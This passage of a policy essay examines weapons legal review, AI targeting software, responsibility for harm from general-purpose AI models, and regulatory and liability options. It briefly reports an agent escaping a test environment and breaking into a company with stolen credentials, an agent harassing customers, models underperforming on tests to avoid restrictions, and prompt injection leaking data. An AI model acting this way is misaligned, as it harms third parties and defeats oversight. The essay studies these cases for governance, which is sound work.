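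Reviewers could also approve future versions of the drone's software in advance, on the condition that each version passes a fixed set of tests on tanks, harvesters, ambulances and buses, and that the army keeps using it in similar terrain. A version that failed any test would go back to the lawyers, even if its average accuracy had improved. Most updates could then go ahead quickly. The arrangement would still miss mistakes nobody thought to test for, such as the one with the grain trailers, unless operators reported them from the field.

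### Is decision-support software a weapon?

Some military software helps staff choose targets but does not guide missiles. It combines drone video, radar and intercepted messages, marks possible targets on a map and ranks them. The staff then decide what to attack and with which weapon. The directive applies only to weapon systems, including those that use autonomy to identify potential targets, cue them to operators or rank selected ones. The same ranking program might therefore be covered if engineers install it in a missile launcher, but not if a headquarters runs it on an ordinary computer.

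CSIS, a research institute in Washington, wants to change this. It argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when and what to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. A practical reason to agree is that a faulty target list can send every aircraft, battery and drone in the force to the wrong buildings, while a faulty missile can hit only one. This could happen even if every weapon worked properly and had passed its own review.

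Article 36 may already cover some of this software, because it applies to "means" of warfare as well as weapons. A country could therefore review a target-ranking program without calling it a weapon. The review's usual questions about fragments and wounds would hardly apply to a ranked list. The reviewer would mainly ask how often the program lists civilian objects as targets, how confident it appears when it is wrong, and whether the staff have time to check its results.

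Opponents of a wider definition can argue that it might also include the weather forecasts, street maps and spreadsheets that staff use to choose targets, and that lawyers could not review every new version of a spreadsheet. Opponents can add that a commander who bombs a school because it appeared on a list has already failed in the duty to verify targets. Reviewing the list might even encourage staff to trust it too much.

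The commander's duty is a good reason not to treat the list as an approval, but the list's error rate still matters. Suppose the software suggests 200 targets a day and four analysts can properly check ten each. The staff would have to either leave the other 160 alone or attack them without a proper check, and under pressure they may attack. A reviewer could foresee this problem before the war from just the expected number of suggestions and the number of analysts.

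A narrower test might separate this program from the spreadsheet. Lawyers could review any software that an armed force intends to use to nominate or rank targets for attack, and leave out general tools that staff merely consult. General-purpose AI models would still be hard to classify, because the same model can summarise intelligence reports and suggest targets. Anthropic has said that US agencies use its models for intelligence analysis and operational planning. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon was not publicly known to have put any such frontier model inside an autonomous weapon as of April 2026.

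If a headquarters program counted as an autonomous weapon system, it might need the approval of three senior officials in addition to legal review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions. The department could keep its definition of a weapon and still require lawyers to examine target-ranking software. Someone could then check how often the program is wrong without the department first having to settle whether it is a weapon.

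### What engineers and lawyers must tell each other

Engineers need to hear from lawyers before testing starts. An engineer may count an attack on an inflatable decoy and an attack on an ambulance as one wrong target each, but to a lawyer the first is a wasted missile and the second may be a war crime if somebody ordered it knowingly. Lawyers have to explain which objects the law protects, so that engineers can put enough ambulances, harvesters and buses into the tests. For a cluster munition, they also have to say whether they need the number of duds in soft ground as well as on a test range.

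Engineers must then give the reviewing lawyers separate error rates for each kind of object and environment, the number of trials behind each rate, and a list of untested conditions. A single accuracy figure would hide a high error rate on one kind of object, such as grain trailers. Engineers must also report any change that makes one of these rates worse, even if they consider the change an improvement.

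If the reviewer approves the drone only for places with little civilian traffic, the people who write the rules of engagement need to know that condition. The directive requires combatant commanders to use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their testing and approval, which they can't do without knowing the limits. Commanders also need the error rates, because an estimate that assumes every weapon will work as designed leaves out cases like the harvester. After an attack, investigators need the drone's records to find out whether the software chose the wrong vehicle or somebody gave it the wrong area. The Senate committee's draft would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic.

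Someone also has to decide what error rate is acceptable, because neither engineering nor legal rules determine it. Engineers can measure how many harvesters the drone would attack, and lawyers can explain what the commander must do to avoid attacking them. For exports of cluster munitions, Congress decided the acceptable rate and published it. For an autonomous weapon, the senior officials who approve it should write down the rate they accept and under what conditions. Otherwise each profession may assume that the other has already found the rate safe or lawful.

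## Who intends the harm when a general-purpose AI model causes it

When an ordinary shell causes harm, the army's intention is the one that counts. A general-purpose AI model involves several parties, and one may want a harm that the others would have tried to prevent.

### Four parties

The developer trains the model. A deployer, usually a business, builds a service on it, such as a clinic's chatbot, and the user makes the requests. Companies that make models already use this division. Anthropic names three "principals" that its model Claude serves: Anthropic itself, the operators who build on the model, and the end users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command with much the same parties, but calls the businesses "developers".

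Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that the model itself, a possible fourth party, has no intentions of its own. Before training, someone has to choose an objective function, a formula that scores the model's outputs, and training then adjusts the model to score better. People also choose the data, the safeguards and the audience. Hilbert therefore treats every output as a mixture of human intentions. Outputs would stop reflecting human intentions only if a system could replace its objective with one that did not derive from any earlier human input, and no existing system can do that.

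This is a good argument for holding people responsible, but it doesn't help an engineer explain why a model did something nobody asked for. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. People had chosen everything about the training, but nobody had intended the agent to learn that goal. Anthropic also acknowledges in *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behaviour can depart from the company's intentions. A model can pursue a goal, in the limited sense that its actions tend towards some result, without being conscious or deserving blame.

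### Four cases

The table shows which parties want the harm in four situations.

| Case | Developer | Deployer | User | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A swindler gets a convincing letter | No | No | Yes | Does what the user asked |
| A patient gets a wrong dose | No | No | No | Probably not |
| An agent breaks into a company to finish a lawful task | No | No | No | Perhaps, as a means |
| A headquarters gets the deadly strike it ordered | Depends on what it agreed to | Yes | Yes | Does what the user asked |

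People already use general-purpose AI models to commit fraud. Bengio and colleagues report that company executives have transferred millions to fraudsters, and that people in one study mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 per cent of the time. The model's developer didn't choose any particular letter or voice, but did influence how readily the model produces them. Hilbert compares the developer to a maker of dice, who doesn't choose the throw but does choose the number of sides and the balance. The developer's responsibility then depends on how specific its intention was and how far it could foresee the harm.

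When a general-purpose model gives a user the wrong drug dose, nobody wants that result, and a military safety engineer would call it a mishap. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of medical questions, though newer models may do better. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a reply to the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, Dobbe (2025) objects to calling such harm unintended. Once developers know that a model makes these errors, they can foresee the harm. Ordinary users often can't spot the errors, so focusing on users' intentions may shift responsibility onto them.

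Dobbe is right about the responsibility, but people can foresee a harm without intending it. The commander at the farmyard does not intend the expected deaths in the house, but still has to justify them. A clinic that knows its chatbot's error rate could have a similar duty to justify that rate, even if it does not want patients to fall ill.

Large numbers of users make even rare problems foreseeable. Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million weekly users, that is 630,000 people. The figure does not show that ChatGPT made any of them ill, but OpenAI can foresee that it will have such users, just as a commander who fires thousands of submunitions can foresee that some will fail to explode.

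The third case involves an agent, a model that can take actions such as sending messages or running programs. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a company that tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassing customers. Hilbert describes a real case in which an operator switched off a model's safety controls for a cybersecurity test. To get a better score, the agent escaped from the test environment and used stolen credentials to break into an unconnected company. The campaign lasted four and a half days and involved about 17,600 recovered actions.

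Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people intend the means they take to their chosen ends. Her remark fits a burglar who chooses to break a window to steal money. In the cybersecurity test, the operator chose the end but the agent found the means, so the remark doesn't show that the operator intended the break-in. The operator may still have been reckless to switch off the controls.

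*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how people assign causes when both humans and an AI contribute to an outcome. Participants saw the AI as the greater cause when a human set the goal and the AI chose the means, and the human as the greater cause when the human set both. They also saw the developer as a major cause, which reduced the causal role they assigned to the user but not to the AI. These are lay opinions about causes, not findings of fault, but they suggest that a company might persuade people to blame its AI agent.

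An attacker who is none of the four parties can also use an agent to cause harm, for example by hiding instructions on a web page that make a visiting agent leak its owner's data. In other cases, the victim may be unable to find anyone responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an owner may die while the agent keeps running, or may hide behind shell companies. It proposes ways to hold the agent, or an entity associated with it, accountable. This would compensate a victim only if the agent or the entity had money that a court could reach.

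In the fourth case, a headquarters uses a model to plan a strike on an enemy column, and the strike kills the soldiers it was meant to kill. The user and the deployer, both part of the armed forces, intended those deaths. The developer may have agreed to such uses, forbidden them or known nothing about them. Nothing malfunctioned, and targeting law determines whether the strike was lawful, regardless of what the developer wanted.

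### How AI safety frameworks sort the cases

Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI and include effects on jobs. They say that the categories can overlap and don't cover everything. For example, their discussion of malicious use includes psychological dependence on chatbots, which may be nobody's aim, and their discussion of malfunctions includes people who deliberately direct an AI system to undermine human control.

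Google DeepMind's researchers sort risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because defences against a hostile person differ from defences against a hostile AI system. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish four areas:

- Misuse: the user intentionally causes harm with the system, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
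- Mistakes: the system causes such harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, and no single one is at fault.

Here, a system produces a harmful output "knowingly" if the reason for that output is present in the model or its training, even if the model can't put it into words. Researchers might find the reason by examining the model's internal activity. If a model jokes about death to a user at a funeral without having been told about the funeral, that is a mistake. To classify the break-in, engineers would have to find out what the agent had learned about whose computers it was entering.

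The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, uses the categories of misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The category of misaligned goals includes simple misunderstandings, such as when a user asks an assistant to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files. The next table applies the definitions to the four cases.

| Case | Bengio and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | OpenAI |
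|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Malicious use | Misuse | Harmful instructions |
| Wrong dose | Malfunction | Usually a mistake | Execution error |
| Break-in | Malfunction | Misalignment or a mistake | Misaligned goal |
| Lawful strike | Unclear | None, if the developer agreed | Harmful instructions, if read literally |

The frameworks agree fairly well except on the strike. For Shah and colleagues, misuse depends on the developer's wishes, so a lawful strike is misuse if the developer has forbidden military use, while even a deliberate attack on civilians is not misuse if the developer has agreed to every military use. Bengio and colleagues describe misuse as deliberately using AI to cause harm, which fits any strike, but they use the term "malicious use" in their heading, and a lawful attack on enemy soldiers presumably isn't malicious. None of these frameworks has a clear category for harm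 that a user may lawfully intend.

Shah and colleagues' scope is almost the opposite of military system safety's. They focus on misuse and misalignment and exclude mistakes, because they think ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from mistakes unlikely. They consider only harm serious enough to affect humanity as a whole, so a wrong dose given to one patient would be excluded anyway. They do say that a mistake could be catastrophic in military applications, where competition may push armed forces to use AI despite the risks.

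### Safety cases for misuse

Shah and colleagues nevertheless borrow the safety case from military safety engineering. They use the definition in a UK Ministry of Defence standard, where a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain that traditional safety cases rely on precise specifications and known failure modes. Developers of AI models discover many of a model's abilities only after training, so their safety cases often have to argue about what the model can do when it works properly.

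To argue that a model cannot help an attacker, a developer works out who might misuse it and how, chooses harmless test tasks that require similar skills, and shows that the model fails them. If the model passes, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are good enough. These include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and giving some abilities only to vetted customers. A red team then plays the attacker and tries to get past the safeguards. Real attackers may put in more effort, so the red team gets advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

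It is becoming harder for developers to argue that their models could not help an attacker. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Tests can also understate a model's abilities. In some experiments, models scored lower when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A developer might therefore wrongly conclude that a model could not help an attacker.

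Safeguards are difficult to assess too. A red team can measure how hard it is to get a dangerous answer, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how to turn this into an estimate of the overall risk. The developer may also update the model without telling the deployer, and Lee and colleagues point out that this undermines a safety case written for the earlier version.

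### Can a model be safe on its own?

A safety case requires a specific use and environment, and a general-purpose model has neither until somebody deploys it. Dobbe argues from system safety that a model therefore cannot be safe in isolation. Safety depends on how the software, people, rules and surroundings work together, so a reliable model is neither necessary nor sufficient for a safe system. A facial recognition system can work perfectly while its owner uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aircraft are sometimes wrong, but flights remain safe because pilots get fresh measurements and know how to respond.

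Dobbe also found the first International AI Safety Report unclear about whose intentions matter, and the second edition does not fully settle this. It defines reliability as how far a system functions as intended by "the developer or user". This works for the wrong dose, since both wanted the right one. But the swindler's letter is what the user intended and presumably not what the developer intended, so by this definition the model was both reliable and unreliable.

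In a related criticism, Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that AI companies confuse safety with a system doing what its makers want, when safety engineers should also look for harm that a system causes by meeting its specification. Khlaaf recommends the American military safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, as a basis for assessing AI, even though the standard excludes intended harm. Khlaaf's view is compatible with that exclusion when the harm is a side effect the maker did not want, such as biased answers from a model that otherwise works as planned, but the two conflict over a warhead, whose specification is to do harm.

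Khlaaf would have developers define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, as makers of self-driving cars do, and assess the risks within those limits. Dobbe goes further, calling safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron and preferring simpler, purpose-built models for many safety-critical jobs. A hospital could follow this advice, because it can choose the software, train the nurses and require a pharmacist to check each dose. When a swindler uses a model to defraud a pensioner, nobody has similar control over the swindler, the pensioner, the bank and the telephone network. The developer can't make all of that safe, but it can make the model refuse some requests.

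### Should AI safety include intended harm?

Armies can leave a warhead's effect out of their safety analysis because a lawyer and a commander consider it before the weapon is fired. When a swindler asks an AI model to write a fraudulent letter, often only the developer and the deployer are in a position to stop it before the model writes it. Shah and colleagues think police and courts deter serious crimes fairly well, but warn that AI could weaken this deterrence by giving many more people the skills to do great harm, helping them avoid detection, and letting them act without accomplices who might have refused.

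Including intended harm also causes fewer contradictions for a chatbot than for an artillery shell, which is made to do harm. A developer that makes its model refuse to write scam letters loses very little of what it wanted the model to do.

One objection is that methods designed for accidents work badly against people who are trying to cause harm. Khlaaf distinguishes between safety, which protects the surroundings from a system, and security, which protects a system from hostile surroundings. Suppose a model's safeguards fail once in a thousand attempts. Someone who makes one harmful request will almost certainly get a refusal, but someone who tries a thousand different wordings has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. A likelihood grade based on ordinary use would therefore badly understate the danger from a determined attacker. The objection is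 a good reason to bring in security specialists, but it doesn't justify ignoring attackers.

Wider safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Bengio and colleagues note that helpful requests about cyberattacks can be hard to tell from harmful ones, so a model that refuses them all also refuses the people who defend hospitals and banks. Developers can reduce this problem by giving some abilities only to vetted customers, but they then have to decide whom to trust.

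Better methods can't answer the objection that engineers lack the authority to decide which intended harms a model may help with. A landlord who asks for an eviction notice wants to put a tenant out of a home, and a newspaper that asks for help with an exposé may want to end a politician's career. Both intend harm, and both may be acting lawfully. Engineers can measure how often a model helps with such requests, but not how often it should. Calling a company's answer a safety decision can make a moral or legal choice look like a technical result. Companies could avoid this by having someone else decide openly which harms the model may help with, and having engineers make the safeguards work. A military commander who makes such decisions at least has law to apply, a lawyer to consult and superiors who can overrule the result.

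## Institutions that could govern intended harmful outputs of AI models

Developers of general-purpose AI models might hope to leave the swindler's letter out of their safety work, as weapon engineers leave out a warhead's intended effect. An argument in four steps suggests that they can't:

1. Weapon safety engineers can leave out intended harm because another institution examines it.
2. That institution relies on a defined weapon, an expected use and a state that answers for the user.
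3. A general-purpose AI model on sale to the public has none of these.
4. A safety regime that leaves out the intended harm such models do therefore needs something to replace legal review.

All four are roughly right, but each needs correcting, and the corrections affect what the replacement would have to do.

### Who looks at the harm that engineers leave out?

Legal reviews of weapons probably don't explain why safety engineers first limited their work to accidents, because the American safety standard is five years older than the formal requirement for those reviews. The reviews better justify keeping that limit. If nobody else examined the warhead's intended effect, officials could sign every safety document for a weapon without anyone asking whether the army may lawfully use it. By that reasoning, safety engineering that covers only accidents is too narrow in armed forces that hold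 no weapons reviews.

Kitchen knives complicate the argument for legal review before sale. New knives get no such review, and hardly anyone thinks they should, although stabbings are predictable. People seem content to leave intended harm to the criminal law when the product is simple, the attacker has to be near the victim, and the police have a fair chance of making an arrest.

### What the reviewer and the commander rely on

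A weapons reviewer compares a known weapon with a known plan for its use, and trusts the state to train the soldiers who will use it and punish those who misuse it. Review gets harder when the weapon keeps changing, as when engineers retrain a drone's software. A commander can judge an attack with whatever weapon is available, but has to know what the target is, who is nearby and what the attack would gain.

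Filling the roles of both the weapons reviewer and the commander for AI means deciding whether a developer may release a model, and then judging each request. Requests are harder to judge because they contain so little information, whereas a commander can at least send up a drone to look at a possible target. The same question about how to get into a locked email account may come from a widow sorting out her husband's bills or a man stalking a former girlfriend.

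### What a public model lacks

A public model has no single use, and its developer may change the model every few weeks. However, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can study how people use it, which an arms maker usually can't do with a shell. Some of the expected use is almost certainly criminal. As an invented example, suppose users send a model a billion requests a day and one in a million asks for help with fraud. The developer should then expect 1,000 such requests every day.

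The developer has little control over the people who send harmful requests. It can close a swindler's account, but he can open another, and it can't court-martial him as a military can court-martial a soldier. If the developer has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, the swindler can run a copy on his own computer without an account.

A business that builds a product on a model restores some of what the model lacks. A clinic's chatbot has a known task, trained staff and an owner whom a patient can sue. An army that buys access to a model is again a state user, although it may disagree with the developer about the contract. The third step is therefore true of the bare model and the open chatbot, but less true of many products built on them.

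### Why not leave it to the police?

Someone could accept all this and still argue that legal review needs no replacement. Fraud, murder and breaking into computers are crimes whether or not someone uses AI to commit them. Criminal courts hear both sides, require proof and can send offenders to prison, without restricting what other people can ask of AI models.

Like fraud, murdering a prisoner is a crime, but states that punish it still review their weapons, because punishing individual soldiers can't correct a weapon whose ordinary use is unlawful. The comparison also helps the objector, though, because weapons reviewers judge normal use. A chatbot's normal use is drafting emails and repairing spreadsheets, so a faithful copy of Article 36 would approve nearly every model and do nothing about people who use them for fraud.

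The replacement therefore can't borrow the reviewer's test. It would have to count foreseeable misuse.

Governance need not cover every intended harm. It is needed most where punishment would come too late, as with an engineered disease, or would seldom come at all, as with a scammer on another continent who writes to pensioners. By contrast, a school can deal with a pupil who asks a model to forge a note excusing him from gym class.

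### Developers' own rules

Developers currently make most of these decisions themselves, using two kinds of document. Usage policies forbid particular uses, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's both forbid fraud. Safety frameworks deal with much rarer and graver harm. They set out which dangerous abilities the developer will test for before release, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what the developer will do if it finds them.

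Developers can act before harm happens, which courts can rarely do. They can close an account, keep a model off the market or train a model to decline a request. They can also react within hours when scammers find a new method.

However, the company writes this test itself and can change it. A developer earns money when its model fulfills a request, and a hospital security team whose request is refused cannot appeal to a court. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups urged the US Senate to let government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They also asked for mandatory, independent audits, because companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary.

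Lawmakers have begun to make these voluntary documents mandatory. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on regulation centred on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will affect other governments. But a duty to follow its own framework holds a company to its commitments without ensuring that they are sufficient. SB 53 also concerns catastrophic risks, so the swindler's letter remains a matter for the usage policy.

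### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 was first drafted for AI systems with a particular task. It classifies many of them by their "intended purpose", the use the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. For example, a system for sorting job applications counts as high-risk, while one for sorting holiday photographs does not. Providers of high-risk systems will also have to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, a concept also found in product safety.

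A system's intended purpose under the EU AI Act resembles the plan of use that a weapons reviewer examines, except that the seller writes it, and no provider will advertise a chatbot for defrauding pensioners. The Act partly deals with changes of purpose by making a business that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool, take on the provider's duties. This works for a recruitment firm that regulators can identify, but not for a fraudster, who is unlikely to comply.

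The Act also bans a short list of practices, much as treaties ban poison and blinding lasers. One ban covers systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It applies whether distortion is the system's objective or its effect. Regulators therefore don't have to prove what anyone intended, a question the American definition of a mishap leaves open.

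The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must test it (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act's preamble mentions intentional misuse and the danger that models will make weapons easier to develop. These duties therefore cover some harm that users intend, provided it is large enough to affect the public as a whole.

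A developer doesn't need permission to release a model, but the European Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply, but it leaves each developer to propose how much systemic risk to the public is acceptable. The Commission can challenge that proposal.

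The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems put on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. One reason the preamble gives is that international law is the more suitable framework for lethal force. This is the same division of labour as in weapon safety, and it makes sense where a state holds legal reviews and trains its commanders. Because the exclusion applies only to exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, the Act still covers the civilian use of a chatbot that a company sells to both armies and schools.

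### A regulator that can say no

American lawmakers have come closer to creating a body that could refuse a model in advance. A 2023 plan from the Office of Sen. Blumenthal would have required developers of sophisticated general-purpose models to obtain licences from an independent oversight body, which could audit them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals that were under consideration on 4 December 2026 but had not become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

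Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the verification. Hashim and colleagues consider this a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act was less far along. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November, and by early December it was a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before release or internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Jacobs said that no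 other industry "gets to police itself". But Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the measures, apart from emergency orders to halt a model, would take 18 months to start.

The third proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has the clearest published test, at least in its July version, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised. That version defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident also had to involve one of three things: help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available; conduct without meaningful human oversight that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a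 person did it; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

The bill's list includes help with weapons, even though the user intends the harm, so the bill doesn't repeat the restriction to accidents. But it would not cover the swindler if he reads each letter before posting it, however much he steals, because a human is then overseeing the conduct. If he leaves an agent to run the fraud unattended, the bill could apply, but only if losses from a single incident exceed $1 billion. At a hypothetical $20,000 per victim, that would take more than 50,000 pensioners.

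For ordinary oversight, the July bill required that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Licensed outside organisations would assess whether the very largest developers had done enough to meet this test, which resembles the proportionality rule for attacks and raises the same difficulty of comparing unlike things. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people. Multiplying the two gives ten expected deaths, so the model would easily pass if it also helped doctors save a few hundred patients. But an auditor cannot work out by multiplication whether the public should accept a small chance of a massacre for that benefit. The benefit test also lacks an absolute limit like targeting law's ban on aiming at civilians, which applies whatever the military advantage.

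The July bill would have given the Commerce Secretary a narrower power to refuse. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million a day for each violation.

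These are sensible protections against an official who wants to punish a company, but it can be hard to prove that a harm is "imminent". If tests show that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, someone may try it next week, in five years or never. A lawyer for the developer would argue that the catastrophe was neither present nor impending. A licensing system like MONITOR's avoids that dispute, because the developer needs approval even if no one has shown that a disaster is close.

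The July bill also excluded risks from lawful activity of the federal government. As in Europe, the drafters left military harm to other law. Applying the exclusion still requires somebody to decide whether a particular use was lawful, and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk does not specify who.

Any of these regulators could also come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the centre's independence. An article on Rep. Lieu's official website mentions White House clampdowns on OpenAI and Anthropic models over possible security risks. A government that both buys models and decides which ones may exist would have the same conflict of interest as an army that appoints its own weapons reviewers.

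Companies that help write the law have their own interests. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### Suing the maker

Courts could also govern intended harm by making developers pay for it. Developers who expect to pay have a reason to prevent harm, and victims receive some compensation. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers.

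A legislature can also shield manufacturers from liability, as Congress did for the American gun industry in 2005. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act stops most lawsuits against makers and sellers of guns and ammunition over harm from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of them. One of its stated purposes is to prevent claims for harm "solely caused" by others when the product "functioned as designed and intended". Congress argued that such claims could burden a whole industry for other people's crimes.

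The statute has six exceptions. One allows a victim to sue over a defect in design or manufacture if someone was using the gun as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. But if a "volitional act that constituted a criminal offense" caused the gun to fire, the law treats that act as the only legal cause of the injury, even if the gun was defective.

A Pennsylvania case shows how broadly that applies. In March 2016 a fourteen-year-old boy picked up a semiautomatic pistol at a house he was visiting. Someone had removed the magazine, so he thought the gun was empty. He pulled the trigger, and a round still in the chamber killed his thirteen-year-old friend, J.R. Gustafson. The boy admitted involuntary manslaughter in juvenile court.

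Gustafson's parents sued Springfield Armory, which made the gun, and the shop that sold it. According to an earlier Pennsylvania court opinion in the case, they argued that the design was defective because nothing stopped the pistol from firing without its magazine, and that its warnings were inadequate. Nine judges heard the case on appeal in 2022. Seven thought the federal statute barred the claim, and five thought the statute was constitutional. The parents still won, because five judges voted for them for three different reasons.

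On 31 March 2025 the state's Supreme Court reversed that result in *Gustafson v. Springfield, Inc* (Justice Mundy, 2025), holding that the statute was constitutional and barred the suit. The exception for defects did not apply because a "volitional act" had fired the gun, as the law blog Product Law Perspective (2025) explains. The parents asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, and the federal government opposed their request in *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2025).

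Nobody intended J.R. Gustafson's death, and Mundy describes the shooting as accidental. A military safety engineer would call it a mishap and grade it catastrophic. Under the statute, it resulted from criminal misuse because the boy meant to pull the trigger, even though he did not mean to fire a bullet. A legal shield against claims for intended harm therefore covered an accident. The parents were complaining about a missing safeguard, which is the kind of problem safety engineers look for.

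In June 2025, the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers over weapons that reach drug cartels. Mexico relied on the exception for companies that knowingly break laws on gun sales. The court found that Mexico had not plausibly shown that the makers helped dealers sell guns illegally, even if they knew that some dealers did. By similar reasoning, a developer that knows about its 1,000 daily fraudulent requests would not necessarily be an accomplice to the fraud.

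### How AI models differ from guns

The 2005 statute covers only firearms, ammunition and their parts, so it doesn't protect AI developers. A supporter of a similar law for AI could point out that models, like guns, have many lawful users and that developers don't choose their customers' crimes, but the comparison is weak in several places.

A gun maker loses control of a pistol when it leaves the warehouse. A developer that runs its own model handles every request, and can use what it learns from earlier requests to refuse later ones. Models with published weights are more like guns in this respect. When Congress shielded gun makers from certain lawsuits in 2005, it also noted that federal, state and local laws already heavily regulated firearms, and the shield covers only manufacturers with a licence. AI developers have no equivalent federal licence. If Congress shielded them before creating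 one, it would remove the lawsuits without a licensing system to replace them.

"Functioned as designed and intended" would also be hard to apply to a model. A pistol that fires when somebody pulls the trigger has functioned as designed. But if a developer trained its model to refuse fraud and the swindler got his letter by claiming to be a novelist, the pensioner's lawyer could argue that the refusal failed and the model was therefore defective. If the developer had never trained the model to refuse anything, its lawyer could argue that the model worked as designed. A shield with that wording would reward companies for leaving safeguards out. Springfield Armory benefited in court in much the same way, although its pistol lacked the feature the parents wanted.

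A liability shield modelled on the gun statute might not cover AI agents, because the statute applies when a person misuses the gun. If an agent breaks into a company to finish a lawful task, perhaps no person has committed a crime. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the act would cover the break-in but apparently not the letter, which the model wrote because the swindler asked. Supporters of the gun industry and of strict AI rules seem to agree, for different reasons, that intended harm is mainly the responsibility of whoever intended it.

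Even without a shield, the pensioner would have trouble winning. She would have to find out which model wrote the letter, if any did, and show that she would have kept her savings if the swindler had written it himself. Courts are also more reluctant to hold a company responsible when another person's deliberate crime comes between its product and the injury. For the gravest harms, damages could exceed everything the developer owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than the size of the harm would justify.

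### A rule about purposes

Some chemicals have both peaceful and lethal uses. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but German troops also used it to gas Allied soldiers at Ypres in 1915. A treaty banning chlorine would deprive cities of a water disinfectant, while a treaty listing only nerve agents would miss chlorine and any chemical weapons invented later.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as one unless it is intended for a purpose the treaty permits and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The treaty therefore allows tear gas for riot control but bans it as a method of warfare.

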